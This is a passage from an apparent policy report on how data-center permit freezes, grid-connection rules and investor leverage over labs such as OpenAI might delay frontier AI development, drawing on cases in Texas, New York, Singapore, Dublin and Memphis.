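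In 2026 ERCOT set out to study the large requests together, in a first round called Batch Zero. It sorts projects into three groups, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026): those already studied enough to connect, those that need study in this round, and those that must wait for a later one. To take part, most developers had to put up $50,000 of security per megawatt by 24 July, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). That comes to $50 million for a data center of one gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 megawatts. ERCOT's deadline for the results is 9 April 2027.

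The developer also needs environmental permits from the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ).

| What the developer needs | Who can refuse | Which projects need it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A place in the grid study, then a connection | ERCOT, which answers to the state's Public Utility Commission | Those drawing 75 megawatts or more from ERCOT's grid |
| A stormwater permit for the building site | TCEQ | All |
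| An air permit | TCEQ | Mainly those that burn gas to make their own power |
| A permit to take river water | TCEQ | Those that rely on rivers |

Local governments in Texas have much less say. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that Hood County rejected two proposed moratoria in February after a state senator warned that it had no legal authority to adopt one. Hill County adopted one in May, then rescinded it a month later when a developer sued for $100 million. San Marcos became the first Texas city with a moratorium in June. Most of the power is therefore held by the state, where the governor names the chairs of the regulators.

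### Texas from June to December

Greg Abbott, the Republican governor, said in November 2025 that he wanted Texas to become an "epicenter of AI development". By the summer of 2026, data centers had angered communities across the state, and he was running for a fourth term. On 10 June he told the Public Utility Commission to make data centers pay in full for the electric infrastructure they need. On 3 August he ordered the commission and ERCOT to audit every data center seeking a connection before approving any more connections.

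The freeze was narrower than the pause on all new data centers that Abbott described. ERCOT said it could stop only connections of 75 megawatts or more, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott orders TCEQ to pause environmental permits for data centers* (2026). Data centers could still go ahead if they were smaller, generated their own power, or were in one of the roughly 50 counties outside ERCOT's region.

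On 21 September Abbott closed most of these gaps by ordering TCEQ to issue no permits for data centers until the audit was complete. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Orders TCEQ to Pause All Permit Issuance* (2026) pointed out that the order would apply to data centers with no grid connection, whose developers may have expected to avoid delays from the August audit. The order could also delay separate companies building power plants for data centers.

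Texas still issued some permits after the order. Baddour (2026), in *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds*, reported that two watchdog groups, FracTracker Alliance and Public Citizen, counted 35 permitting actions in the weeks that followed. An automated filing system had kept approving construction permits. TCEQ suspended 17 permits, shut the system down and required developers to file on paper.

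Abbott lost the election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had promised a stricter pause. Ten days later his office told TCEQ that ERCOT had finished gathering information about effects on local communities. TCEQ resumed normal reviews on 16 or 17 November (accounts differ), although ERCOT had not yet reported its findings. The first permit after the restart appears to have gone to SpaceX for a $24 billion project (Kern, 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*).

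Only the environmental half of the freeze had ended. ERCOT was still holding back approvals for large new connections, although Tom's Hardware's *Texas lifts freeze on 1,800+ data center projects in Greg Abbott U-turn* gives the impression that the whole queue was moving again.

This had not changed by 3 December, when KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reported that ERCOT planned to finish the audit by 10 December and present it to the commission on 17 December. Hinojosa takes office on 19 January. She has pledged to stop all data center approvals until the legislature passes new protections for household electricity bills and gives communities more control over development. The legislature's regular session ends on 31 May, and new rules would probably take effect in September.

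This timetable gave developers two months' notice of Hinojosa's promised pause, and so a reason to hurry to get permits before it began. Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects, estimated that another 6 to 10 GW of gas generation for data centers could win approval before her inauguration, according to *Texas Restarts Data Center Permitting* in The Crude Life, an oil and gas newsletter.

### New York and the wider backlash

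In July, New York Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, paused the construction of data centers above 50 megawatts for a year, and President Trump criticised her for it. She had less to stop than Abbott did. In January, New York's grid operator had 48 large projects in its queue, with a total demand of just over 11 GW (World Construction Network), about 2% of the demand in the Texas queue.

Maine's legislature also passed a moratorium bill, but the governor vetoed it. Oregon had already stopped data centers on state land, and in October it froze their air and water-discharge permits until July 2027. Georgia's governor-elect plans a pause too. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have introduced a bill for a nationwide moratorium. This would prevent developers from moving to a more permissive state, but Trump strongly supports new data centers, and the bill has little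 chance while he is president.

Public opposition goes well beyond these states. Voters approved limits on data centers in 44 of 45 local votes in November, with median support of about 77% both in counties that voted for Trump and in counties that voted against him, according to *Election Aftershocks* (2026) from Morning Energy, an energy analyst's newsletter. It also cites polling in which support for a data center nearby fell from 43% to 21% in a year. Sunnucks's *Blue blowout* puts the count of local votes at 40 of 41 and reports 372 moratoria and 43 permanent bans nationwide.

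### Why the Texas queue overstates demand

Abbott justified the August audit by pointing to 474 GW of requests to connect to ERCOT's grid, more than five times the grid's record demand. Data centers accounted for about 90% of the requests, or some 427 GW. S&P Global's *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (2026) put data centers' grid demand at about 64 GW for the entire United States in 2025 and expected 13.5 GW in Texas in 2026. The Texas queue is also larger than the 300 GW of data center capacity that developers have announced nationwide for 2027 to 2030.

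At the end of 2024 the queue was only 63 GW. McEntush (2026), in *Why Texas Is Making Data Centers Wait*, blames the growth since then on developers who apply at several sites for what may be one project, and on speculators who have no customer yet. He works for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI, so he has some interest in blaming the application process, but the state's regulator agrees with him. Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the Public Utility Commission, said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here".

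Morning Energy estimates that leaving a finished site without power for a year, with the chips already delivered, costs $8.4 million to $14.7 million per megawatt. Before construction, a developer has spent less than $1 million per megawatt. A developer who needs one working site and expects some refusals will therefore apply for several. If more officials refuse, developers will apply in even more places. The queue can thus grow because building has become harder, which makes its length a bad measure of whether a restriction is working.

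More careful counts are much lower. Cobler (2026), in *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers*, reported that ERCOT expected to audit 250 to 300 large projects with about 200 GW of demand. Zeitlin, in *What a Bluer Texas Means for Energy and Data Centers*, cites figures from the research firm Modo Energy, which counts 25 GW under construction in Texas, 4.6 GW with permits and another 90 GW that developers have only announced or submitted for grid studies.

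Even the amount under construction is uncertain. The property firm Cushman & Wakefield puts it at 4.7 GW, less than a fifth of Modo's figure, according to Life:Powered's *Data Centers Can Lower Your Electric Bill*. A difference that large probably comes from definitions, such as whether a campus counts in full once work starts on its first building. On either figure, developers are building a small fraction of what they have asked for.

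### How much a pause delays

Rystad Energy, a research firm that forecasts data center construction, provides the best estimate of the pauses' possible effect. It expects developers to add 121 GW of capacity in the United States between 2027 and 2030, out of the 300 GW they have announced. The firm gives little or no weight to projects with no customer or power supply, and counts a project as delayed if it starts up at least three months late.

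| Rystad's scenario | Capacity delayed | Share of the 121 GW |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No new pause in Texas | About 1 GW | 0.8% |
| New Texas pause from January to September 2027 | About 3 GW | 2.5% |
| The same pause, with agencies taking six to eight months to issue approvals afterwards | About 7 GW | 5.8% |
| Pauses last another year | More than 10 GW | More than 8% |

In the last of these scenarios, the country would have 170 GW installed at the end of 2029 instead of 177 GW, a shortfall of 4%. Rystad expects developers to finish most of the delayed capacity by the end of 2030.

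Under the delay formula, a one-time loss of 4% of compute sets AI progress back by about five days if effective compute grows 15× a year, and by only about two weeks if physical compute is not growing and algorithms improve 3× a year. This calculation is crude because it treats all data center capacity as if it ran AI and spreads the loss evenly over every developer. A pause that affected one lab's main campus would set that lab back much more. But the estimate would have to be too low by a factor of ten or more for a Texas pause to have much effect on the frontier.

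The effect is so small mainly because a permit pause blocks new approvals but leaves existing ones in force. A data center that opens in 2027 generally got its permits before anyone in Texas talked about a freeze. Rystad finds that about half of the capacity planned for 2027 and 2028 is already under construction or has a roof on. Only 16% of the planned capacity it expects still needs an approval. Ordinary construction delays are a bigger problem for developers. They already push over 20 GW, nearly a third of the capacity Rystad expects for 2027 and 2028, past its planned year.

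Hinojosa could go further and stop projects already under construction, which Modo's Brandt Vermillion told Zeitlin would change the outlook greatly. But she has reportedly said that her moratorium would apply only to new permits, and a broader order might expose the state to claims like the $100 million suit in Hill County. Vermillion thinks that if Hinojosa spares projects that already have permits, developers should worry more about getting enough chips. If so, electricity isn't the limiting input in Texas, and some of the buildings delayed by a pause would have had no chips to put in them anyway.

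Other forecasters think the pauses matter more. Just before the election, Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026) of the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote in *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* that a long permit freeze in Texas was the biggest single risk to the American buildout. They expected net additions of 62.2 GW nationally in 2028 alone, close to 30% of it in Texas and most of it not yet under construction. Rystad's forecast implies only about 72 GW for 2027 and 2028 together, so a freeze would put more at risk in their forecast than in Rystad's. SemiAnalysis's results on earlier restrictions were similar to Rystad's, though. In September, it had found about 20 GW of planned capacity in places with local moratoria and estimated that only 1.5 GW faced delay, since most of the rest had legal protection or would not need the affected approval until the moratorium had expired.

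ABI Research's *2026 U.S. Midterm Elections to Slow New Data Center Construction* (2026) predicts that building will slow sharply from 2027. This is a press release for a report the firm sells, and it doesn't estimate how much capacity developers will lose. It agrees that most of the 70 GW under construction will go ahead. In the days after the election, shares in CoreWeave, which builds and rents out AI data centers, fell by almost 19%, and Oracle's fell by 9%. Republicans lost control of Congress in the same election, so the falls can't be attributed to Texas permits alone.

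All of these forecasts assume a fairly short pause. If Texas, New York and several other large states refused approvals for five years, they would hold up projects that are now only planned, including much of what developers want to open after 2028. Rystad's figures partly show this, since extending the pauses by a year more than triples the delayed capacity. It is unclear whether any governor has a reason to hold out that long.

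### Bills, water and AI safety

In a letter of 3 August to the heads of the commission and ERCOT, Abbott (2026) gave his aims as affordable energy, a reliable grid and enough water for communities. He didn't mention AI. He asked about each project's tax breaks, power supply, cooling, noise and owners, but not what its computers would do. The August order applied equally to AI, cloud storage and cryptocurrency mining.

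People who want to slow AI might reasonably say that the motive for delaying a data center is unimportant, because it opens a year late either way. Concern about bills and water also has bipartisan support, which a halt for the sake of AI safety might not get. Barkin and colleagues looked at 20 candidates for governor. Nine wanted a pause and eleven wanted conditions, with about as many Republicans as Democrats in each group.

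But how long the pause lasts depends on the motive for it. A developer can answer a complaint about bills by paying for grid upgrades, and a complaint about water by installing closed-loop cooling. Each concession removes a reason for the pause without changing anything about the AI. The complaint about bills may even turn into an argument for more data centers. Alabama Power recently filed to cut its customers' rates by $160 million in 2027, citing revenue from large data centers as the main reason. Life:Powered, an advocacy group that favours building, uses this to argue that data centers lower bills when they pay their full costs. If Texas voters came to believe that, a governor who had paused data centers to protect household budgets would have little reason to continue the pause.

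Refusing power to data centers also can't target only hazardous models, and the large training clusters that worry safety researchers may be the easiest to move. ABI expects these clusters to go to remote campuses with their own power, to federal land and to countries such as Canada, while data centers that run finished models move into cities and existing telephone exchanges. Developers have long avoided limits on power in this way. If they do so again, the modest delays above would be an upper estimate of the effect on training.

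The audit could be more useful to AI safety than the pause. A state that wanted to oversee large training runs would first need to know where the big data centers are, who owns them and how much power they draw. Texas is now collecting this information for more than 400 projects, 95% of which had responded by early December. The commission and ERCOT have also asked the legislature to require data centers to register with the state, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces PUC And ERCOT Actions Protecting Residential Ratepayers*.

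The information has gaps, however. Holland & Knight's *Data Center Industry Responds In Wake Of Texas' Dynamic Regulatory Changes* (2026) reported that state regulators conceded in August that they had no explicit authority over the questions about community impact and would rely on what developers volunteered. Individual answers stay confidential unless the developer agrees to publish them. By 3 December, only six projects had indicated that they would agree. ERCOT thought developers were nervous about giving exact locations and offered to publish the county instead. To learn anything about training, regulators would still have to ask which chips a site contains and who uses them.

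### Raising the price of a place on the grid

Rystad thinks the lasting change in 2026 will come from rules that make grid capacity more expensive to reserve. From January, Virginia will require new large customers to commit for 14 years and put up as much as $1.5 million in collateral per megawatt, thirty times the security that Texas asked for in July. Morning Energy compared ten utilities' terms for large customers and found that eight bill for 70% to 90% of the power a customer contracts for, over 10 to 20 years, whether or not the customer uses it. Texas's Senate Bill 6, a 2025 law, makes applicants pay for most of the grid upgrades they need, prove that they control their site and disclose duplicate requests. Under draft rules, a project that withdrew would also lose 80% of the security left after paying the utility's costs, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses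 Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026).

Such rules already apply in states with more than half of planned American capacity, and Rystad expects pending or promised rules to raise the share to about three-quarters. They are clearly more likely to last than a pause, because they have support in both parties and no governor has to keep renewing them.

But these terms do very little to slow a developer with money. By Morning Energy's figures, a company with chips waiting for power loses $1.5 million per megawatt in one to two months of delay. It would gladly put up that much as collateral, which it may get back, to secure its connection. The projects that can't afford the terms are mostly speculative ones with no customer, and Rystad had already left most of those out of its forecast.

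The rules may even help frontier developers. ERCOT's planners can't tell real projects from speculative ones in a queue of 474 GW, which delays every project in it. If higher charges drive out the speculators, the remaining projects could get their connections sooner. Those projects would belong disproportionately to the largest cloud companies and the AI labs they supply. ABI already sees investment concentrating in companies that can pay for their own generation and grid upgrades.

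A pause delays rich and poor developers alike, so it is the stronger restriction while it lasts. To slow the leading labs by price instead, a state would have to charge closer to the $8.4 million to $14.7 million per megawatt that they lose in a year of waiting. A charge that large would be hard to defend as the cost of wires and substations, which is the justification that won these rules support in both parties.

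## How builders got round earlier limits on power: Singapore, Dublin and Memphis

The Texas and New York freezes are too recent to show what developers do when a limit lasts for years. Earlier limits do show this. Singapore stopped releasing land for data centers in 2019, and Ireland almost stopped offering them new grid connections in 2021. In 2024, the Memphis utility couldn't supply enough electricity for the first large cluster built by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Developers kept building despite these limits. Some moved to where they could get power (displacement in place), and others stayed and generated their own (displacement in source).

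### Singapore and Johor

Singapore's government limited data centers through land, most of which it controls. In the five years to early 2021 it approved 14 of them on industrial state land, with room for 768 megawatts (MW) of computing equipment, according to the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Written reply to PQ on new data centres* (2021). That was up from 307 MW in the previous five years. Officials worried about electricity, water and the country's climate commitments. In 2019 they told the industry they would release no more state land for data centers for the time being, and would allow no new ones on state land already in use.

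The government ended the pause on 20 July 2022 by inviting applications again, according to *Launch of pilot Data Centre* (2022) from IMDA, the country's digital regulator. To qualify, a new data center could use at most 1.3 times as much electricity in total as its computers used, which leaves little for cooling in a tropical climate. It also needed the top grade of a green building certificate, a plan for cutting its carbon emissions and some wider benefit to Singapore's economy.

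More than 20 proposals came in. A year later, the Economic Development Board (EDB) gave four of the applicants about 80 MW between them, according to its *Four data centre proposals selected as part of pilot Data Centre* (2023). A developer turned away in 2019 had therefore waited four years for the chance of a share. A second round ended in August 2026 with 50 MW each for four companies, which must run at least half of their capacity on green energy (EDB's *Four Data Centre Proposals Selected as Part of Second Data Centre* (2026) mentions biomethane and low-carbon hydrogen).

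Many builders didn't wait and went instead to the Malaysian state of Johor, just across a narrow strait, which has cheaper land and power and quick access to Singapore's undersea cables. The table shows the capacity of working data centers in both places. Singapore's 2021 figure comes from its Ministry of Trade and Industry, and Johor's comes from W.Media's *Johor* (2024), which cites the research firm DC Byte. The rest come from two reports by the property consultancy Knight Frank, *Data Centre Atlas 2026* (2026) and *Data Centres Global Forecast Report 2026* (2026).

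| | Singapore | Johor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | about 1,000 MW | about 10 MW |
| 2025 | 1,110 MW | 872 MW |
| Mid-2026 | 1,118 MW | 1,110 MW |
| 2027 (forecast) | 1,154 MW | 1,740 MW |

Singapore's government gave a higher total of more than 1.4 gigawatts (GW) in February 2026, probably because it counts data centers that companies run for themselves. A widely repeated figure of 1,500 MW for Johor in 2024 includes sites that were still unbuilt. Johor's working capacity that year was 397 MW, according to *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026) by AMRO, a research body that monitors East Asian economies.

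AMRO thinks the Singapore pause helped Johor grow, along with cheap electricity, plentiful water and Malaysia's neutrality between the United States and China. The pause probably doesn't account for all of that growth. If Singapore had kept approving 154 MW a year, its average for the five years to early 2021, it would have approved about 570 MW more by August 2026 than it awarded in its two competitions. Johor has opened about twice that amount and has another 8,542 MW planned or under construction. Singapore might have approved more once the AI boom began, but the pause clearly didn't leave the region with less computing capacity.

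Singapore doesn't seem to have minded data centers being built in Johor instead. When the Economic Development Board announced the 2023 winners, it listed their plans to link their sites to data centers abroad among their merits. The government wanted to save its own land and electricity, and building in Johor did that, though it would not have helped someone who wanted less AI.

Johor has since introduced its own limits. A committee of 20 state and federal agencies has checked each project's power and water needs since April 2024, and Johor rejected about 30% of the applications submitted between June and October that year. The Straits Times' *Data centres use just over 1% of Johor's treated water output* reported that operators of the 19 data centers now running asked for 73 million litres of water a day and got permission for 21 million. The data centers opened anyway, some with treated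 wastewater or cooling systems that use less water. Builders may already be moving on to Batam, an Indonesian island also close to Singapore, where a developer plans a 360 MW site for Nvidia chips.

### Dublin after 2021

In November 2021 Ireland's energy regulator, the CRU, told grid operators to offer a data center a connection only if this was consistent with the needs of the electricity system. The CRU had said it didn't want a moratorium, but the law firm William Fry says in *CRU Publishes Long Awaited Final Policy on Data Centre Connections* that the criteria were so strict that they amounted to one. The criteria stayed in force until December 2025.

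Data centers' electricity use rose in each of those four years. It grew from 2,490 gigawatt-hours in 2019 to 7,663 in 2025, according to the government's statistician, quoted in Echo Live's *Data centre electricity consumption up 10%, CSO says*. The Star's *Ireland data centres consume more power than houses* (2024) gives their share of Irish electricity as 5% in 2015, 18% in 2022 and 21% in 2023. By 2025 it was 23%, not far below the 28% used by all Irish households, according to the Central Statistics Office (CSO).

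The explanation is the same as in Texas, where a pause on new approvals left existing ones alone. Operators with connection agreements from before 2021 went on filling their buildings with servers. They still have a lot of room: the grid operator, EirGrid, expects the demand it has already contracted for to take data centers to 31% of national electricity by 2034. (Knight Frank repeats a forecast of nearly a third by 2026, which now looks much too early.)

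The effect of the restrictions is easier to see in new construction. Knight Frank expects Dublin's capacity to grow by 12% between 2025 and 2027 and London's by 74%, although a new grid connection in parts of west London can take ten years or more. Growth in Amsterdam's data center capacity also slowed, from 17% a year before a second moratorium in 2022 to 9% a year afterwards, and Google, among others, expanded in the north of the Netherlands instead. So a limit on connections can slow a city's growth a great deal, but this takes years, and these figures don't count what the same companies built elsewhere in the meantime.

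Ireland now sets conditions for connecting new data centers to the grid instead of refusing them. Under the policy of December 2025, summarised in DLA Piper's *New Irish Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2026), a data center that wants a connection above 10 megavolt-amperes (roughly 10 MW) must provide new generation on its site or nearby that can run on demand. According to Knight Frank, this generation must match the full size of the connection. The Irish Times reported in *New data centres must generate and supply electricity to wider market* (2025) that the generators must also supply homes and businesses. Eventually, new renewable power from within Ireland must cover at least 80% of the data center's annual demand. O'Neill and Loughrey, in *Re-balancing the Digital Bargain*, describe the policy as the end of a "reactive, moratorium style approach".

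In effect, the Irish regulator requires new data centers to switch to a different source of power, as developers elsewhere do to get round a limit. Pure Data Centres is one of the first to build this way. It plans 110 MW of gas generation and batteries, roughly twice the 54 MW that its campus will reach. The spare capacity is presumably to cover breakdowns and maintenance, and to provide the power it must supply to others.

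### Memphis and Southaven

xAI, now called SpaceXAI, didn't wait for a regulator to suggest generating its own power. In June 2024 it announced that it would put a cluster called Colossus in a disused appliance factory in Memphis, Tennessee. By its own account, it had 100,000 Nvidia chips running 122 days after work began. A cluster that size needs 125 MW before cooling, far more than the local utility could deliver that summer. The Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal power company that supplies the utility, approved 150 MW for the site in November 2024, and a new substation was ready to deliver it in May 2025. xAI covered the gap of about eight months with gas turbines on trailers.

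xAI had no air permit for the gas turbines powering Colossus, its Memphis data centre. The county health department accepted that turbines on site for less than a year didn't need one. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents local opponents, replied that federal law contained no such exemption, and in spring 2025 it published aerial photographs showing 35 turbines with a combined capacity of about 420 MW. In June the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, gave notice that it intended to sue. In July the county granted a permit for 15 turbines totalling 247 MW. By then Colossus had been running for most of a year and was connected to the grid.

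xAI went on to do the same thing on a larger scale for Colossus 2, also in Memphis. It bought an old power station site in Southaven, just across the state line in Mississippi, and again ran turbines there as temporary equipment without an air permit, which the state's regulators allowed. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency declined to exempt portable turbines of this kind from its rules for stationary ones. In March Mississippi's permit board approved 41 permanent turbines for the site. The NAACP sued in April over the ones that xAI had been running without a permit.

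Both disputes may have helped the people who live near the turbines, since the permits limit emissions, but they did very little to slow xAI's AI development. xAI could install a turbine in weeks, while opponents needed months to document it, give notice and get a regulator or court to act. The permits then made much of the generation lawful. In Southaven, xAI also combined the two kinds of displacement by changing both its source of power and the state whose regulators had to approve it.

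### What it costs to move or to self-supply

Moving to Johor saved developers money. Knight Frank estimates the capital needed to build everything now planned in each city. Dividing by the capacity gives about $12.5 million per megawatt in Johor and $16.1 million in Singapore, excluding chips. JD Supra's *Singapore Announces Data Center Capacity Allocation Call* cites a lower cost for Singapore, $14.5 million per megawatt, which was still the second highest in the world in 2025.

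Developers who move abroad mostly lose time. Epoch AI follows one large site in Johor, where builders began clearing land in June 2023. The first 50 MW was running by the end of 2024, at most 19 months later, and 240 MW was running by January 2026. The site now has 473 MW and computing power equal to 584,000 H100s, nearly as much as the stockpile of H200s that Beijing held up in Hong Kong. Later projects may be faster, because Malaysia's national utility has cut the wait for a grid connection from 36 months to as little as 12, according to The Star's *TNB’s RM43bil grid modernisation gears up for rapid growth* (2026). But moving abroad can expose a developer to another lever, export controls. Since November 2026, exporters have needed an American licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia.

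Changing the source of power is quicker but more expensive. In Memphis it saved xAI about eight months. By Morning Energy's estimate of what an idle site loses, those months were worth $0.8 billion to $1.5 billion for a 150 MW site. xAI hasn't published what the turbines cost. If they cost $2 million per megawatt, and the site needed two megawatts of turbines for each megawatt of load, as in Dublin, buying them outright would have cost $600 million, plus fuel, and xAI would still have owned them when the grid connection arrived.

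Eight months is also longer than the average gap between Chinese and American models, which has been seven months. A lab that fell that far behind its rivals could lose investors and customers as well as the use of its chips, so developers are willing to pay a lot to avoid the wait.

### Whether power limits frontier training

All this suggests that for frontier training, electricity is currently mainly a cost and a source of delays at particular sites. In Knight Frank's worked example, a Malaysian data center drawing 50 MW around the clock pays up to 260 million ringgit a year for electricity, or about $1.3 million per megawatt. The Johor site that Epoch AI follows cost $17.9 billion, or $38 million per megawatt, including chips. Spread over five years, that is $7.6 million per megawatt a year, so electricity is only about 15% of the combined yearly cost. If the price of power doubled, computing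 there would cost about 15% more.

Malaysia came close to trying this when it changed its electricity tariffs in July 2025. Knight Frank's example data center now pays nearly twice what it paid before, but AMRO expected an increase of 10% to 14%, and the two figures are hard to reconcile. Either way, data centers' electricity use more than doubled in the year to March 2026, reaching 1.05 GW, according to The Star's *TNB demand surges on data centre expansion* (2026). The working data centers had agreements for up to 4.5 GW, so on average they were using less than a quarter of the power set aside for them. Some of the rest is for unfinished buildings, but most of these operators were evidently not short of electricity.

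Limits on power still delay some projects. In inner Tokyo, the wait for a new connection can be as long as ten years. The Business Times' *Johor data centres hit ‘time to power’ bottleneck* reported that Johor has enough power stations but not enough lines and substations, and that connection dates now decide which projects go ahead on time. The property firm JLL estimated that 57% of data center projects worldwide were at least three months late last year, according to Khaleej Times' *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026), though JLL also blames residents' objections and equipment shortages.

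Renting turbines, as in Memphis, also gets harder as more companies do it, because the few dozen spare turbines that one company can find would not be enough for a whole industry. Knight Frank notes that gas plants big enough for Japan's expected demand could take up to ten years to build. If AI's electricity needs keep outgrowing the supply of turbines and transformers, power could become the limit on frontier AI development. Refusing to connect data centres to the grid would then matter much more than it did in Singapore or Dublin.

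### Governing AI through a service everyone uses

One objection to limiting grid connections applies even where power is scarce. Most data centers serve the general public, so a limit affects hospital records, online banking and video calls as well as AI training, and an electricity meter doesn't show which of these a building is running. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) argues more generally that nobody can cleanly separate the dangerous uses of AI from the ordinary ones, which makes AI harder to control than nuclear weapons were. On this view, a government worried about a few very large models should regulate the models rather than the grid.

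The objection holds for refusing power to data centers in general, but it is weaker against rules for very large users. The Irish policy applies only to data centers above 10 megavolt-amperes, so it doesn't affect homes, factories or small server rooms. On the earlier figure of 25 MW for 20,000 H100s, a 10 MW connection can run about 8,000 of them. In a year of training at 40% of peak speed, they would perform roughly 10²⁶ operations, the level at which President Biden's executive order required developers to report. So a threshold chosen to protect the Irish grid happens to be close to one chosen for AI safety. Newer chips do more computation per watt, so a regulator would have to lower the power limit over time to keep the two thresholds close.

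Large loads are also fairly easy to find, though less so than one might expect. The Irish statistics office has no separate category for data centers in its electricity data, so it identifies them by searching for the names of known operators, reading industry reports and examining customers with very high consumption. That works in a small country, but a larger one would do better with a register like the one Texas regulators have asked for.

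Officials can also attach conditions to a connection, and some of these already depend on what the computers are for. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said in February 2026 that Malaysia has limited approvals for a year or two for data centers that don't serve AI, because of their electricity and water use, while AI projects keep their priority (TechRepublic, *Malaysia Data Center Growth Surges as Johor Capacity Tightens*, 2026). Singapore chose its 2026 winners partly because they would bring computing power for AI. Both governments have used their control over land and power to get more AI by treating it differently from other computing. A government that wanted to limit AI could use the same procedure to require reports of large training runs, though none of the conditions in Singapore, Ireland or Johor does this.

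Such conditions would bind a developer only for as long as it needed the grid connection. A company that can run entirely on its own turbines could refuse the connection and avoid the conditions. Officials could then control it only through its gas supply and its air permit, and in Memphis the permit came a year late. Ireland's policy may make such conditions easier to avoid in the long run. To protect the grid, the regulator requires every large new data center to have enough generation to match its connection, which will also give data centers the power they need to run without the grid.

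## Investors' money and the restructuring of OpenAI

An AI company that can pay its own bills doesn't need investors. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta are close to that position. The four planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77% in a year, according to a Financial Times count reported by Tom's Hardware. They can pay for most of it with profits from advertising, online retail, software and cloud services. A shareholder who dislikes their AI plans can sell the shares, but the sale takes no money away from the company.

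OpenAI and Anthropic depend much more on other people's money, which comes from lenders, suppliers and investors who buy shares. Lenders mostly finance data centers, often through firms such as CoreWeave that rent out computing power. Suppliers invest in a lab, which then spends much of the money on their chips or cloud services. A lab that spends more than it earns has to keep going back to these funders, and each time they can refuse or ask for something in return.

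A few investors provide the largest sums. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) reported that in February 2026 Amazon committed $50 billion to OpenAI, and Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank committed $30 billion each. These commitments made up 90% of the $122 billion round that OpenAI completed in March. Any one of the three could have left the round at least $30 billion short by declining to invest, but Amazon and Nvidia sell computing power and chips, so they have a strong interest in OpenAI buying more of both.

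Outside investors also have some indirect influence over the four giants. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). That includes at least $110 billion to Amazon over ten years (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*). If investors stopped funding the labs, Amazon would lose some of the demand it is building for and would probably build less.

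### A funding deadline and two attorneys general

SoftBank has come closest to using money as a lever over a frontier lab, though its aim was to make OpenAI a more ordinary company rather than a more cautious one. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. It later added a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' returns. In March 2025 SoftBank agreed to lead a $40 billion funding round, which would shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI didn't change its corporate form by the end of the year.

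To restructure, OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to block it. Delaware's, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. California's, Rob Bonta, supervises charitable assets held in his state. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) reports that OpenAI first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business, and that Jennings opened a review in October 2024. After she and Bonta pressed the company, it agreed to keep the nonprofit in charge of a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.

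Both attorneys general dropped their objections in October 2025. The conditions are in Jennings's announcement and in California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which Bonta's office and OpenAI signed:

- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission and may not weigh shareholders' financial interests.
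- The Foundation's safety committee can require precautions, up to halting a model's release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair may attend all meetings of the company's board but can't be a member of it. Within a year, one more director must serve only on the Foundation's board.
- The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, a change of mission or a move of headquarters out of the state.
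- Senior managers must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and a San Francisco court settles disputes.

Critics had wanted more. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer group, told The Markup (2025) that a for-profit OpenAI should pay the nonprofit at least $30 billion for giving up control, and he wanted Bonta to investigate the price. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) said the petition rested on "serious misconceptions". Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee, helped organise other letters asking the attorneys general to block the restructuring altogether. According to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*, Hedley saw two "silver linings" in the result: the directors' duty to put the mission first on safety,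 and the committee's power to halt releases.

The states won real concessions, and SoftBank's deadline probably helped them, because OpenAI stood to lose up to $20 billion if the dispute ran past December. But the states lost most of their bargaining power once their attorneys general had agreed not to object. The Foundation keeps control only while it holds a special class of shares, and its own board decides whether to give them up. California would get three weeks' notice of a change of control and could go to court, but the memorandum gives it no veto.

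None of the conditions limits how much computing power OpenAI uses or how fast it trains new models. The settlement also made it easier for OpenAI to raise far more capital. The $122 billion round five months later was three times the size of the one SoftBank had led. The restructuring was probably a loss for anyone who wanted slower AI development, even with the new powers over safety.

### What the states have enforced

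OpenAI has narrowly met the condition on directors. On 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, as its second director with no seat on the company's board. Its remaining nine directors sit on both boards. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of the agreement after one year, concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirement but missed its intent. Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

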